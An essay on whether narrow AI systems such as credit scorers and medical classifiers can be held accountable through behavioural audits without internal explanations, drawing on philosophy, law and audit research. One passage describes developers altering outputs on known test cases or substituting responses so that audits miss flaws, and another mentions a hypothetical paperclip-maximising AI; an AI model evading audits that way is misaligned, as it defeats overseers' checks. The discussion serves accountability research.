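# Can a narrow AI system be held accountable without explaining its reasons?

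## What accountability, transparency and behavioural auditing mean

A narrow AI system is a program that does one task in one domain, such as scoring loan applicants, flagging patients who may have sepsis or matching DNA samples. Banks, hospitals and courts act on the outputs of these systems, though often nobody there can explain how the system reached a particular one. Outsiders can still test the outputs. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether such testing is enough to hold a system's makers and users to account, or whether accountability also requires the reasons behind the outputs.

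In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) illustrate the problem with a hypothetical lawsuit. A bank uses a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because it deliberately withholds applicants' race from the algorithm. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been dropping steadily. Someone then submits ten genuine applications that a separate panel of human judges considers equally good, and the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

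How much the bank can find out next depends on the kind of algorithm. With a complicated neural network, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, the algorithm judges people by race. A decision tree is a branching series of simple tests that a person can read, so an auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of people who were born, or once lived, in mostly poor areas. Address would then stand in for race, and hiding race from the algorithm would achieve very little.

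The ten applications strengthen the case against the bank, though how much so few cases can prove is a statistical question. If the falling approval rate were the only evidence, the bank could reply that recent black applicants were perhaps worse risks. Because the applicants were matched beforehand, the bank can no longer say this, or must at least dispute the panel's judgement. The test shows, without anyone examining the system's internals, that the algorithm treats these applicants differently, but it doesn't show which piece of information makes it do so.

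Bostrom and Yudkowsky then list what society should want from an algorithm that replaces human judgement: responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility, predictability and (half in jest) a tendency not to make innocent victims scream with frustration. If a system lacks transparency, so that nobody can examine its internals or its reasons, how many of the other criteria can it still meet?

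Institutions can still be held responsible for a system that cannot explain its reasons, at least in principle. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) quotes a principle of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, under which institutions are responsible for their algorithms' decisions even when a detailed explanation is not feasible. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry that, in practice, officials who already hide behind procedure will find it even easier to hide behind a disinterested machine. A closed system can also be only partly audited, since auditors can run the ten-application test but cannot search for the address rule. Incorruptibility means resistance to deliberate manipulation, such as a smuggler placing an oddly shaped object beside a pistol to fool a luggage scanner. Testers can attack a closed system too, but a failed attack does not prove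 that another attacker would fail.

Predictability fares worse. The bank may know quite well how many of its loans will go bad, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky want predictability for the people whom the algorithm governs, just as courts follow precedent so that citizens can plan their lives. An applicant cannot plan around a rule that nobody can state. The frustration also remains in full for someone whom every bank turns down for reasons that nobody can discover. So the loss of transparency harms applicants more than auditors.

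### Who answers to whom

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European Union governance, defines it more narrowly as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The consequences can include fines, lost careers and bad publicity. Bovens requires that consequences be possible because this distinguishes being called to account from giving out information voluntarily.

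Under this definition, transparency helps accountability but does not replace it. A bank that published its model's code would be transparent but might still be accountable to nobody.

The actor is always a person or an organisation. Johnson points out that an algorithm cannot have obligations, respond to questioning or face consequences, so its designers and users must. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, adds that when an official uses a score to make a decision, as is common, the account has to cover both how the score was produced and what the official did with it.

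In the mortgage lawsuit, the bank is the actor and the court is the forum. Internal reasons, the factors inside the system that produced an output, matter at some of Bovens's steps but hardly at all at others.

The bank begins by giving its account. It can report approval rates, default rates and the checks it ran before launch without anyone examining the model's internals. It can also defend its decision to adopt the system by showing what it knew at the time. Explaining why it refused this applicant is harder, because a complete answer would include whatever influenced the model's output, which a bank with an opaque model does not know.

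If the court suspects that address drives the refusals, an expert with access to the model's internals could check this directly. An expert without that access could resubmit the same applications with different addresses and see whether the answers change. So if somebody has already thought of address, the court could investigate it with or without the model's internal reasons.

The evidence needed to judge a system depends on the standard. If a rule forbids unequal results, evidence of the results may be enough. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that much of US law also considers intent, which a test of outputs cannot reveal. The model's parameters cannot reveal it either; evidence of what the developers intended is in their records and testimony.

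A court can fine the bank without knowing the mechanism, but the bank needs to know about the address rule to remove it. Otherwise, it can only retrain the model and test it again, or withdraw it. Blame is also harder to divide when the mechanism is unknown. Johnson compares algorithms with a collapsed bridge, where investigators find the beam that failed and then ask whether the manufacturer, the designer, the installer or the people controlling the traffic broke the norms of their trade. She argues that algorithms mostly lack such norms and that writers on accountability pay too much attention to opacity. She seems right about norms, but her investigators start from a known cause. If they didn't know which beam had failed, they would know only that the bridge fell and who might be responsible.

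### Three things called "reasons"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "reasons", which people use for at least three things.

In one sense, a system's reasons are the factors in its calculation that changed the output. In the decision-tree version of the mortgage case, for example, a past address in a poor area pushed an application below the approval threshold. "Internal reasons" here refers to such factors.

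Another is the justification, which is the bank's case for using this rule, target and data. The bank would have to explain why it predicts default from past loans, if loan officers may have discriminated when they made them, and why a person's childhood neighbourhood should count at all. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, holds that accountable decision-makers must give decision subjects (the people they make decisions about) this kind of justification for their system's outputs.

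The applicant also receives a statement, perhaps a letter saying that her income was too low. Whether she has a right to a statement and whether the statement is true are separate issues.

Each of these can be present without the others. The auditor who reads the decision tree knows exactly which factor caused the harm, but the bank may still have no justification for using it. The bank's letter may cite income when address made the difference. This is a real risk when a separate method produces the explanation after the decision. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that explanations derived only from inputs and outputs are often unreliable.

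An honest statement can also fail as a justification. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) gives the example of a public servant who ranks job candidates with rating software. Asked why she relied on it, she says truthfully that it looked like the fairest and most accurate method available, given her time and training. Unknown to her, the software is unsuited to that kind of post, so no reasonable person should accept her reasons, even though she has revealed them.

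Opening the model would not necessarily have helped her. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that faults often begin outside the model, in the purpose it is used for or in its designers' assumptions. Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook, where around 2017 one part of the feed-ranking formula gave a "reaction" five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify or drop the weighting.

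### What an auditor gets to see

An audit is a systematic assessment, usually against criteria set beforehand. A behavioural audit examines a system's inputs, outputs and real-world results, but not its internals. For example, in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an auditor sends cases from a fixed pool, one at a time, to a yes-or-no classifier already in use. The auditor sees the decisions, and sometimes a confidence score, but never the parameters or the training data. The auditor aims to establish, with as few queries as possible, whether the classifier stays within a set tolerance for unfairness.

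Auditors can have more access than this, or less. For the mortgage algorithm the main levels would look as follows.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Use in the mortgage case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome records | Study past decisions and results | Compare approval and default rates by group |
| Black-box | Submit chosen inputs and see the outputs | Run the ten applications; change an address and resubmit |
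| Grey-box | See some internal information as well | Read the raw score behind a "yes" or "no" |
| White-box | Examine parameters and internal values | Trace how address affects the score |
| Documentation and training data | Read design records, code and the data behind the model | Learn why the bank chose this target and these past loans |

Casper and colleagues call the last row "outside-the-box" access. Other writers define the categories differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count training data as part of white-box access, while Cen and Alur's white-box auditor sees the source code and training procedure but typically not the data. Two "white-box audits" may therefore have little in common. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, replace the labels with a sequence of access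 levels: the prediction, then the raw score, then the network's hidden layers one by one, from the output inward.

Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the parameters to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. They regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit because documents cannot replace it. The same training data can produce many different models, so an auditor who has read everything about the bank's data still does not know how the bank's model treats applicants. They concede that black-box access is not always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues argue that deeper access allows much more scrutiny. These positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since the minimum for a meaningful audit can easily be too little for a rigorous one.

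Researchers disagree more sharply over whether an auditor can trust the outputs. Cen and Alur say that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters under audit can misreport their preferences. That claim looks too strong, because it assumes that the system the auditor tests is the one the bank uses on its customers. Casper and colleagues note that developers who know about a test can alter the outputs on the test cases and leave the flaw in place. Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, later built an experiment around a similar trick, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input.

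### Why narrow systems are a favourable case

Narrow systems should be the easiest to audit by their behaviour, because they do one task and the auditor knows what counts as doing it well. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its individual moves, but they were justifiably confident that the moves would tend towards winning positions.

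The outcomes can also be counted. Goyal and colleagues measure the fairness gap of a small classifier as the absolute difference between its average predictions for two groups. If the bank's algorithm approved 60% of white applicants and 45% of black applicants, the gap would be 15 percentage points. New York City's law on automated hiring tools calls for similar figures, including selection rates by sex and ethnicity. Counting has limits even here, because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

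The range of inputs to a narrow system is also known. Casper and colleagues object to black-box testing partly because AI systems accept so many possible inputs that no auditor can cover them. This objection is weaker for a system that reads loan forms than for a chatbot, but it still applies, since a form with twenty fields and ten possible entries in each allows 10<sup>20</sup> different applications. The auditor can draw a sensible sample of these because they know what a realistic application looks like.

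### Detection and entitlement

The mortgage case raises two questions that people often treat as one. The detection question is whether outsiders can find and prove a system's faults without knowing its internal reasons. The entitlement question is whether the people who use a system owe reasons to those it makes decisions about, even when nobody has found a fault.

Suppose a thorough audit finds that the bank's algorithm predicts default accurately and treats equally qualified applicants alike. A rejected applicant may still want to know why the bank refused her. Suppose instead that the bank truthfully tells her that her old address counted against her. She then has a reason, but her case alone does not show that the bank discriminates. Experiments and audits can provide direct evidence about whether the algorithm is inaccurate or discriminatory, but even a very low error rate does not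 by itself determine what the bank owes her.

Loi and Spielkamp distinguish the practical benefits of accountability from its value as part of democratic self-government. They imagine a company that supplies a government with software for high-stakes decisions. The company's principles are ethically and economically sounder than those the government asked for, and the community is better off as a result, but the officials do not understand the logic they are applying. An auditor looking for harm might well find none. On the democratic view, citizens could still object that their government is using power over them that it cannot explain.

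## Philosophical arguments: can a good track record replace an explanation?

A bank that cannot explain its algorithm may still be able to tell a court that the algorithm has predicted defaults well for years. Whether that is enough depends on when people are justified in relying on something whose workings they don't understand. People constantly rely on thermometers and doctors in this way. Philosophers disagree about how far such reliance is justified for machine-learning models, and many of their examples come from medicine.

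### Medicine's unexplained treatments

In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Alex John London (2018) complained that medical professionals overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue actuarial methods, which use statistical formulas to combine facts about a patient into a score. In 2019 he argued that the demand for medical AI systems to explain themselves assumes a kind of expertise that suits structural engineers, who can say why a bridge needs a particular beam because they know how loads and materials behave. Doctors often lack such knowledge. They had evidence that aspirin and lithium helped patients, but they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

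London adds that explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancers and died at a higher rate than the control group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though there was presumably a plausible explanation of why each would work.

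London would have regulators treat a predictive system much as they treat a drug. Developers would test it on data from varied settings and look for the conditions in which its accuracy drops. They would then run a prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the moment of use, and compare the results with standard care. Regulators would approve the system only for the task it had been shown to do well, and hospitals would keep auditing it. London calls a blanket preference for systems whose calculations doctors can follow a "lethal prejudice", because some patients will go undiagnosed if doctors choose such a system over a more accurate one.

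Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against that charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. Their position has at least practical support, since an accurate system helps nobody if doctors ignore it. Creel (2020) reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that doctors have declined to use diagnostic aids that reduce error, and that one commonly cited cause is that the aids give no reasons.

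The comparison with drugs also supports less than it seems to. A drug trial tests whether an intervention helps, by comparing patients who take the pill with patients who don't. A test of a model's accuracy shows only whether its predictions come true. London gives the example of a system that associates a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with readmission to hospital. The association may help predict readmission, but it doesn't tell a doctor what to do, which is one reason he also asks for prospective trials.

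Another difference is that a chemist can confirm that a pharmacy's lithium tablets contain what the trial tablets contained, whereas good test results don't prove that a hospital runs the version of a model that the developers tested.

### Reliability as a justification

London's argument fits process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. For example, someone who sees a cup on a table in good light is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about optics, because eyesight in good light is usually accurate.

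In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this idea to computer simulations and call their view computational reliabilism. They hold that people are right to trust a simulation's results when the simulation is a reliable process, even though it is opaque. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

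Each of these has a rough counterpart for a narrow system such as a credit scorer, but they don't all suit an outsider:

- Verification means checking that the program correctly performs the calculation its designers intended. Someone has to know that calculation and examine the code.
- Validation means comparing the outputs with the world, for instance predicted defaults with real ones. An auditor can do this without seeing inside.
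- Robustness analysis tests whether results survive changes in the assumptions. An outsider can alter an applicant's income slightly and resubmit the form, but only someone who can rebuild the model can vary its training data or settings.
- A history of implementations helps only if the earlier systems resemble the new one in the ways that matter, and judging this takes some knowledge of how people built them.
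- Expert knowledge includes the judgement of those who chose the method and know where it usually fails.

A behavioural audit can cover only validation and part of robustness analysis. Computational reliabilism therefore supports purely external testing less than its name suggests. It supports the claim that nobody has to trace the internal reasons for a particular output, provided that somebody knows a fair amount about how the system was developed. In the mortgage lawsuit, that person would probably work for the bank, and the court would have to get the knowledge from records and testimony.

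### Where a track record can mislead

A track record measures how a system performed on particular cases under particular conditions. Suppose a system that reads medical scans is right about 950 of 1,000 patients in a test. It is right about only 60 of the 100 patients scanned on an older type of machine, and about 890 of the other 900. If a second hospital uses the older type for half of its scans, the same system will be right there about 79% of the time, rather than 95%.

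London would reply that the second hospital should test the system before using it and keep checking it afterwards. This works well if results arrive quickly and the hospital thinks to compare the two scanners, but less well for mortgages, where a default may come years later, or when nobody has guessed which difference matters.

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which help identify what the second hospital lacks. Functional transparency is knowledge of the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, including its hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others. The hospital would benefit from enough functional transparency to learn that image quality affects the diagnosis, and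 enough run transparency to learn that few of the training images came from the older machine.

Creel describes a case in which this sort of knowledge exposed a problem. Google researchers wanted to know which features an image-recognition network used to identify dumbbells. They started from random noise and repeatedly altered it so that the network rated it as more like a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with arms lifting them, probably because the training photographs rarely showed dumbbells without arms. Creel thinks the researchers probably would not have discovered this from the network's successes alone, unless they already had a theory of what was wrong. She is probably right, though a tester who happened to try a photograph of a dumbbell lying on the floor might have noticed the problem.

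Another objection is that a doctor who knows only that the scan reader is right 95% of the time doesn't know whether it is right about her patient. If that patient's image came from the older scanner, the scan reader's 60% accuracy on such images is more relevant. There may be narrower groups within that one, and the narrowest possible group contains only this patient, for whom there is no record. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference class problem.

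Reliabilists can reply that doctors face the same problem. A doctor who prescribes a drug that helps seven patients in ten doesn't know whether it will help a particular patient, but she is justified in prescribing it. That seems a good defence of relying on the system, though it is less satisfactory as an account to a forum such as a court, which often has to judge a single decision rather than the system's overall record.

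For a single decision, the doctor lacks functional transparency about this case. Creel discusses LIME, a tool that queries a model about similar cases and fits a simple formula to the answers. It might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the basis for a diagnosis of flu. Creel considers this a real gain because it can reveal an odd correlation, such as a toe injury that counts towards short-sightedness. But the original model never works from such a list, and she doubts that the formula would help much in finding problems with how that model functions. Meeting the objection would therefore require knowledge that the available tools supply only approximately.

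Sometimes the recorded outcomes are wrong too. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 people in each of two groups commit another crime after release, but the police arrest 200 in one group and 100 in the other. A model that estimates the chance of another arrest will rate the first group as twice as risky. If an auditor checks the model against arrest records, its track record will look excellent.

Creel gives a real example of this problem. American courts have used risk scores in bail and sentencing decisions, and these scores often rely on prior arrests, although the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race. She argues that neither the algorithm nor its code would reveal this fault. An investigator needs run transparency, in particular knowledge of how people collected the data. This is a problem for the view that opening the model is the remedy, because an expert could trace every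 calculation inside it and still miss the distortion.

A reliabilist can reply that such a model was only shown to be reliable at predicting arrests, not crime. London makes a similar point about a well-known model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Its prediction was accurate for patients who receive the usual intensive care, but using it to decide who needs that care would be a mistake. This reply is correct, but it makes the track record depend on first deciding what the system should predict, and more testing against the same records won't settle that question.

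In some cases, nobody sees the outcomes needed to judge a system's track record. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, detect about 600 million collisions a second and keep only about 100. Some have considered using deep learning to choose which to keep, and others object that nobody could reconstruct why the system discarded a collision. If it discards an interesting one, physicists won't discover the error from later results. Lenders likewise don't learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, although they could approve a few of them at random, at some cost, and see who repays.

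Answering these objections does not mainly require structural transparency, which matters more for ordinary programming errors. Comparing outputs can reveal some of those errors too. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two popular software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed, but they then had to examine numerical details to bring the two packages into agreement.

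### A double standard for machines and people?

Human experts also learn from limited experience, misjudge individual cases and absorb the distortions in the records they study. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing an applicant, but she may have invented them afterwards without realising it, and the applicant's clothes may have mattered more. The psychological research that Zerilli and colleagues cite suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Young (2022), summarising research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, reports that people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly think they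 understand how other people decide.

Zerilli and colleagues still want explanations, but of the kind that people already give one another. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance", which means explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and reasons instead of by mechanism. For example, we can explain that Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. Similarly, an insurer could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Zerilli and colleagues object when regulators ask for much more than this, as a House of Lords committee did in 2018 when it suggested delaying the use of deep neural networks for some high-impact decisions until the networks could produce thorough explanations.

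They think the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. For parole decisions or medical screening, they recommend certification and "performance-based auditing", which periodically checks whether the decision-maker does the work properly. For ranking web pages, certification alone may be enough. However, if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, they think a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified.

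Their reply to the objection that nobody can punish an algorithm looks weak. They say machines need no incentive to behave well because nothing tempts them to behave badly. That may be true of the program, but the company that sells or uses it has plenty of incentives to behave badly. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) is about deliberate opacity, which companies routinely excuse by citing trade secrets or the fear that applicants will game the system. The comparison with human brains doesn't justify this secrecy, because a loan officer's brain isn't kept opaque for commercial reasons.

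Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some algorithmic decisions need an explanation in terms of the system's design. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability system, which pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to correct it. An investigator who stopped there would miss the designers' mistake of relying so heavily on one sensor.

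Engineers can change such a design more easily than anyone can change how a loan officer thinks. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do, so algorithms should meet a higher standard by default, though the drawbacks of that standard may sometimes outweigh the reasons for it. Knowing the design would also have helped detect the weakness behind the crash. A tester could have exposed it from outside by feeding the system a false reading, but she would have been much more likely to try this if she had known that the design relied on a single sensor.

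Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that every system has reasons of the everyday kind. An image classifier may depend on a combination of pixel values such as x<sub>1</sub><sup>7</sup> · 1/x<sub>2</sub><sup>3</sup> · x<sub>4</sub> · ∛x<sub>5</sub>, which doesn't correspond to any belief that someone could put into words. A simplified explanation might be easy to read, but nobody could check that it matched what the classifier computes. For these "proper black boxes", they settle for explanations of the design. Those would help an engineer, but learning about a network's layers would not help a patient understand her own diagnosis.

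Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the position of Zerilli and colleagues as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Hill attacks the second premise, which seems to be the decisive one, because two equally opaque decision-makers can differ greatly in how they go wrong. Human thinking evolved slowly and works in much the same way in everyone, so its failures are familiar, whereas AI systems come from many different datasets, methods and goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. His more ordinary worry, which suits narrow systems better, is that an algorithm may discriminate and hide it in new ways, while human prejudice is at least predictable.

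But Hill's reason for trusting people is also a track record. People accept the opacity of their colleagues partly because they have long experience of how colleagues fail. Hill concedes that opaque AI might not differ from people in any relevant way if there were only one kind, it had evolved slowly, and people had observed it for a long time and found it as predictable as humans. A narrow system can come closer to this than AI in general. If nobody retrains it, a typical credit model gives the same answer to the same form every time, whereas a thousand loan officers will not. The case for a higher standard is therefore strongest when a system is new or changes often, and it should weaken as sound evidence accumulates about how the system fails.

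In a 2025 review of the arguments about explainability in medicine, Blackman finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. This distinction is sensible because a doctor who receives a prediction can compare it with what she knows about the patient, which partly answers the objection about individual cases. Muralidharan and Savulescu, writing in 2026, argue that what they call algorithmic justifiability serves fairness, trustworthiness and contestability better than openness about a system's inner workings does.

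Even if people and machines deserve the same standard, that standard could be higher than the one people meet now. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) demands transparency on the grounds that opaque decisions threaten a person's autonomy, and this argument applies equally to a hiring committee and a hiring algorithm.

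## Philosophical arguments: are people owed reasons for decisions about them?

A lender refuses a woman's mortgage application because of a score from a model that nobody can explain. She complains, and the lender sends her an independent audit, which found that the model predicts defaults accurately and treats equally qualified applicants alike. She complains again, and the lender writes that her short loan history counted against her. After a third complaint, the lender justifies counting loan history at all.

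Suppose the lender is honest throughout and nobody has found a fault in the model. Philosophers disagree about which of these documents, if any, the lender owed her. Some laws give people a right to reasons, but she could have a moral claim to them even where no law grants that right.

### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, to improve its schools, and used the results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares people in the teachers' position with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. Two officers arrest him without knowing the charge, and he is executed a year later without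 learning it.

Vredenburgh thinks Josef K. lacks "informed self-advocacy", a group of abilities that people use to look after their interests within an institution. People need to be able to influence the rules and to plan their conduct around them, for instance by spending years gaining the qualifications for a job. They also need to be able to challenge decision-makers' mistakes and unfair actions.

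To decide whether an important interest justifies a right, Vredenburgh borrows a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats rights as limits on what people and institutions may do at their own discretion. A proposed right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

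She argues that self-advocacy is important in institutions that are hierarchical and hard to avoid. The people at the top make the rules and hand out benefits and penalties. Their institution's power over those below who cannot leave is legitimate only if those people can at least follow the rules and correct mistakes. Private firms can be institutions of this kind when they distribute something so valuable that people can hardly choose to do without it. A mortgage lender is plausibly such a firm, at least where few people can buy a home without borrowing.

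The main alternative to an explanation is the audit report. Vredenburgh considers the objection that audits already produce evidence of unfairness, so explanations are a needless expense. She answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for them but got none. Each application included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

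Behm managed this without an explanation, but his father was a lawyer, and Vredenburgh thinks most others in his position would not have complained. Non-experts often can't see what is wrong with using a particular piece of information. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it.

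This example weakens the case for audits less than it seems to. Behm's evidence was a test score that a friend passed on, whereas auditors are experts who can recognise discrimination and report it on behalf of everyone affected. If discrimination were the only worry, a public body that ran regular audits could protect people who have no lawyer in the family.

The argument works better for mistakes in a single case. Suppose the refused applicant spent six years repaying a car loan and the credit bureau has lost the record. An audit of 10,000 applications, including hers, could still find no problems. The audit report lets her conclude that the lender probably doesn't treat people like her worse as a group, and may keep her from bringing a discrimination claim she would lose. It doesn't help her check her own file or plan a better application.

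With the statement about her loan history, she can do both. She can ask for her file and discover that the car loan is missing. If the file is correct, she can build a history by borrowing and repaying, or try a lender that gives it less weight. This information can be useful even to people who can't change the result. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of someone whose health insurance request is denied because of a pre-existing condition. That person can look for another insurer, or vote for changes to the healthcare system.

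Vredenburgh thinks decision-makers owe people something slightly different from that statement: the relevant rules, the main reasons for those rules, and general facts about what causes the outcomes the rules are meant to select for. For a lender, these would include facts about what helps people repay loans. She prefers such facts to a list of changes that would have altered the model's output, partly because they encourage people to become better borrowers instead of just raising their scores. To provide these facts, the lender needs functional transparency, Creel's term for knowledge of a system's high-level rules, but doesn't have to trace the calculation behind a particular score.

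The burdens of such a right are harder to justify. A simple explanation may leave out what mattered, a detailed one may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert, and tailoring every explanation to its recipient would be very expensive. Vredenburgh would let decision-makers describe their rules in general terms and give people free expert help in using the descriptions. Welfare caseworkers used to provide this kind of help in Indiana. After the state automated its eligibility process in a pilot programme, people denied for "failure to cooperate" had nobody to call to find out which document or signature was missing.

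A general description can sometimes be enough. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, although many claimants had seasonal or irregular work. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when she was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing how the system had processed their case.

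This was possible because the method was simple arithmetic. Vredenburgh accepts that no simple rule accurately describes some systems, and for those her answer depends on the stakes. If a high-stakes system imposes harms or distributes entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to meet the rules. If it distributes other benefits, rougher explanations may be acceptable if everyone is equally able to use them. She treats credit as an entitlement, so the mortgage model would fall under the stricter standard. But she thinks applicants would need less detail about any one model if the government made banks use several different ones.

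The applicant may also object that the lender never properly considered her. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites work by Grant, Behrends and Basl on how algorithmic systems can fail to give people due consideration. If the lender never asked whether a short loan history means much for someone who has always paid her rent on time, telling her so afterwards would not put it right.

### Why accuracy may not be enough

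London and others defend opaque systems by pointing to their results. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) replies that even someone who cares only about results should want explanations, because people using an accurate system can still make inaccurate decisions.

He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Some of them could then revise their answers after seeing those of an AI system that was right 86% of the time. This group was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without the system, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI assistance in evaluating job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did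 worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

Buijsman expects explanations to help people judge when to follow a system, but his evidence is mixed. People's decisions hardly improved when researchers showed them which features had influenced an output, or what change would have altered it. He replies that current tools don't produce real understanding, since people who use them are no better at predicting what the system will do with new cases. In a few studies, people relied less on wrong answers when researchers designed explanations for the particular task to make the system easier to check. These findings give a lender little reason to use the explanations available now, though they do give engineers a reason to develop better ones.

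Buijsman also has an argument that does not depend on results. Even if a court could reach the right verdict without hearing the defendant, most people would think she should have the chance to speak. The mortgage applicant similarly has an interest in influencing what happens to her, even if the lender would make the same decisions either way. She may also accept every fact in her file but reject the lender's conclusion, and she cannot argue against the reasoning behind it without knowing what that reasoning was.

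Buijsman would still allow opaque models in important decisions, as long as somebody can explain the decision. He thinks this is possible when the system's output is not more or less the decision itself. For example, one system for sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of estimating whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor can then explain her diagnosis by the test results, which she understands. Similarly, a health insurer automatically pays claims that a model scores above a threshold, and its employees assess the rest without the model's help, so an employee can explain every refusal.

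A mortgage lender could copy the insurer by approving high-scoring applications automatically and leaving the others to loan officers who don't see the score. A refused applicant would then receive a loan officer's reasons.

The automatic approvals could still cause a problem. Suppose the model approves 70% of applicants with long loan histories and 40% of those with short ones, and loan officers approve half of the remaining applicants in each group. Then 85% of people with long histories get a mortgage, but only 70% of people with short ones. The officers can explain every refusal, yet the whole gap comes from the model's sorting, which nobody can explain. Buijsman says that approved claims need no contesting, which is true for the people whose claims the insurer approves, but automatic approvals can put other people at a disadvantage. The lender would need to audit its approval rates as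 well as explain its refusals.

### Judging outcomes instead

Taylor agrees that explanations would be valuable because they could help people see whether a decision was fair, protect their autonomy and notice wider social harms. But she doubts that automated systems can supply explanations that do all this.

On Taylor's account, one can at least partly explain a decision by naming a factor without which it would have gone the other way. The applicant's short loan history is such a factor. But the applicant might reasonably ask why it made a difference. A long history may matter because it is a sign of responsible borrowing, or merely because people who have one tend to be wealthier. Taylor thinks the second basis is arguably less fair and could entrench inequality. So the applicant needs to know why loan history counted, as well as that it did.

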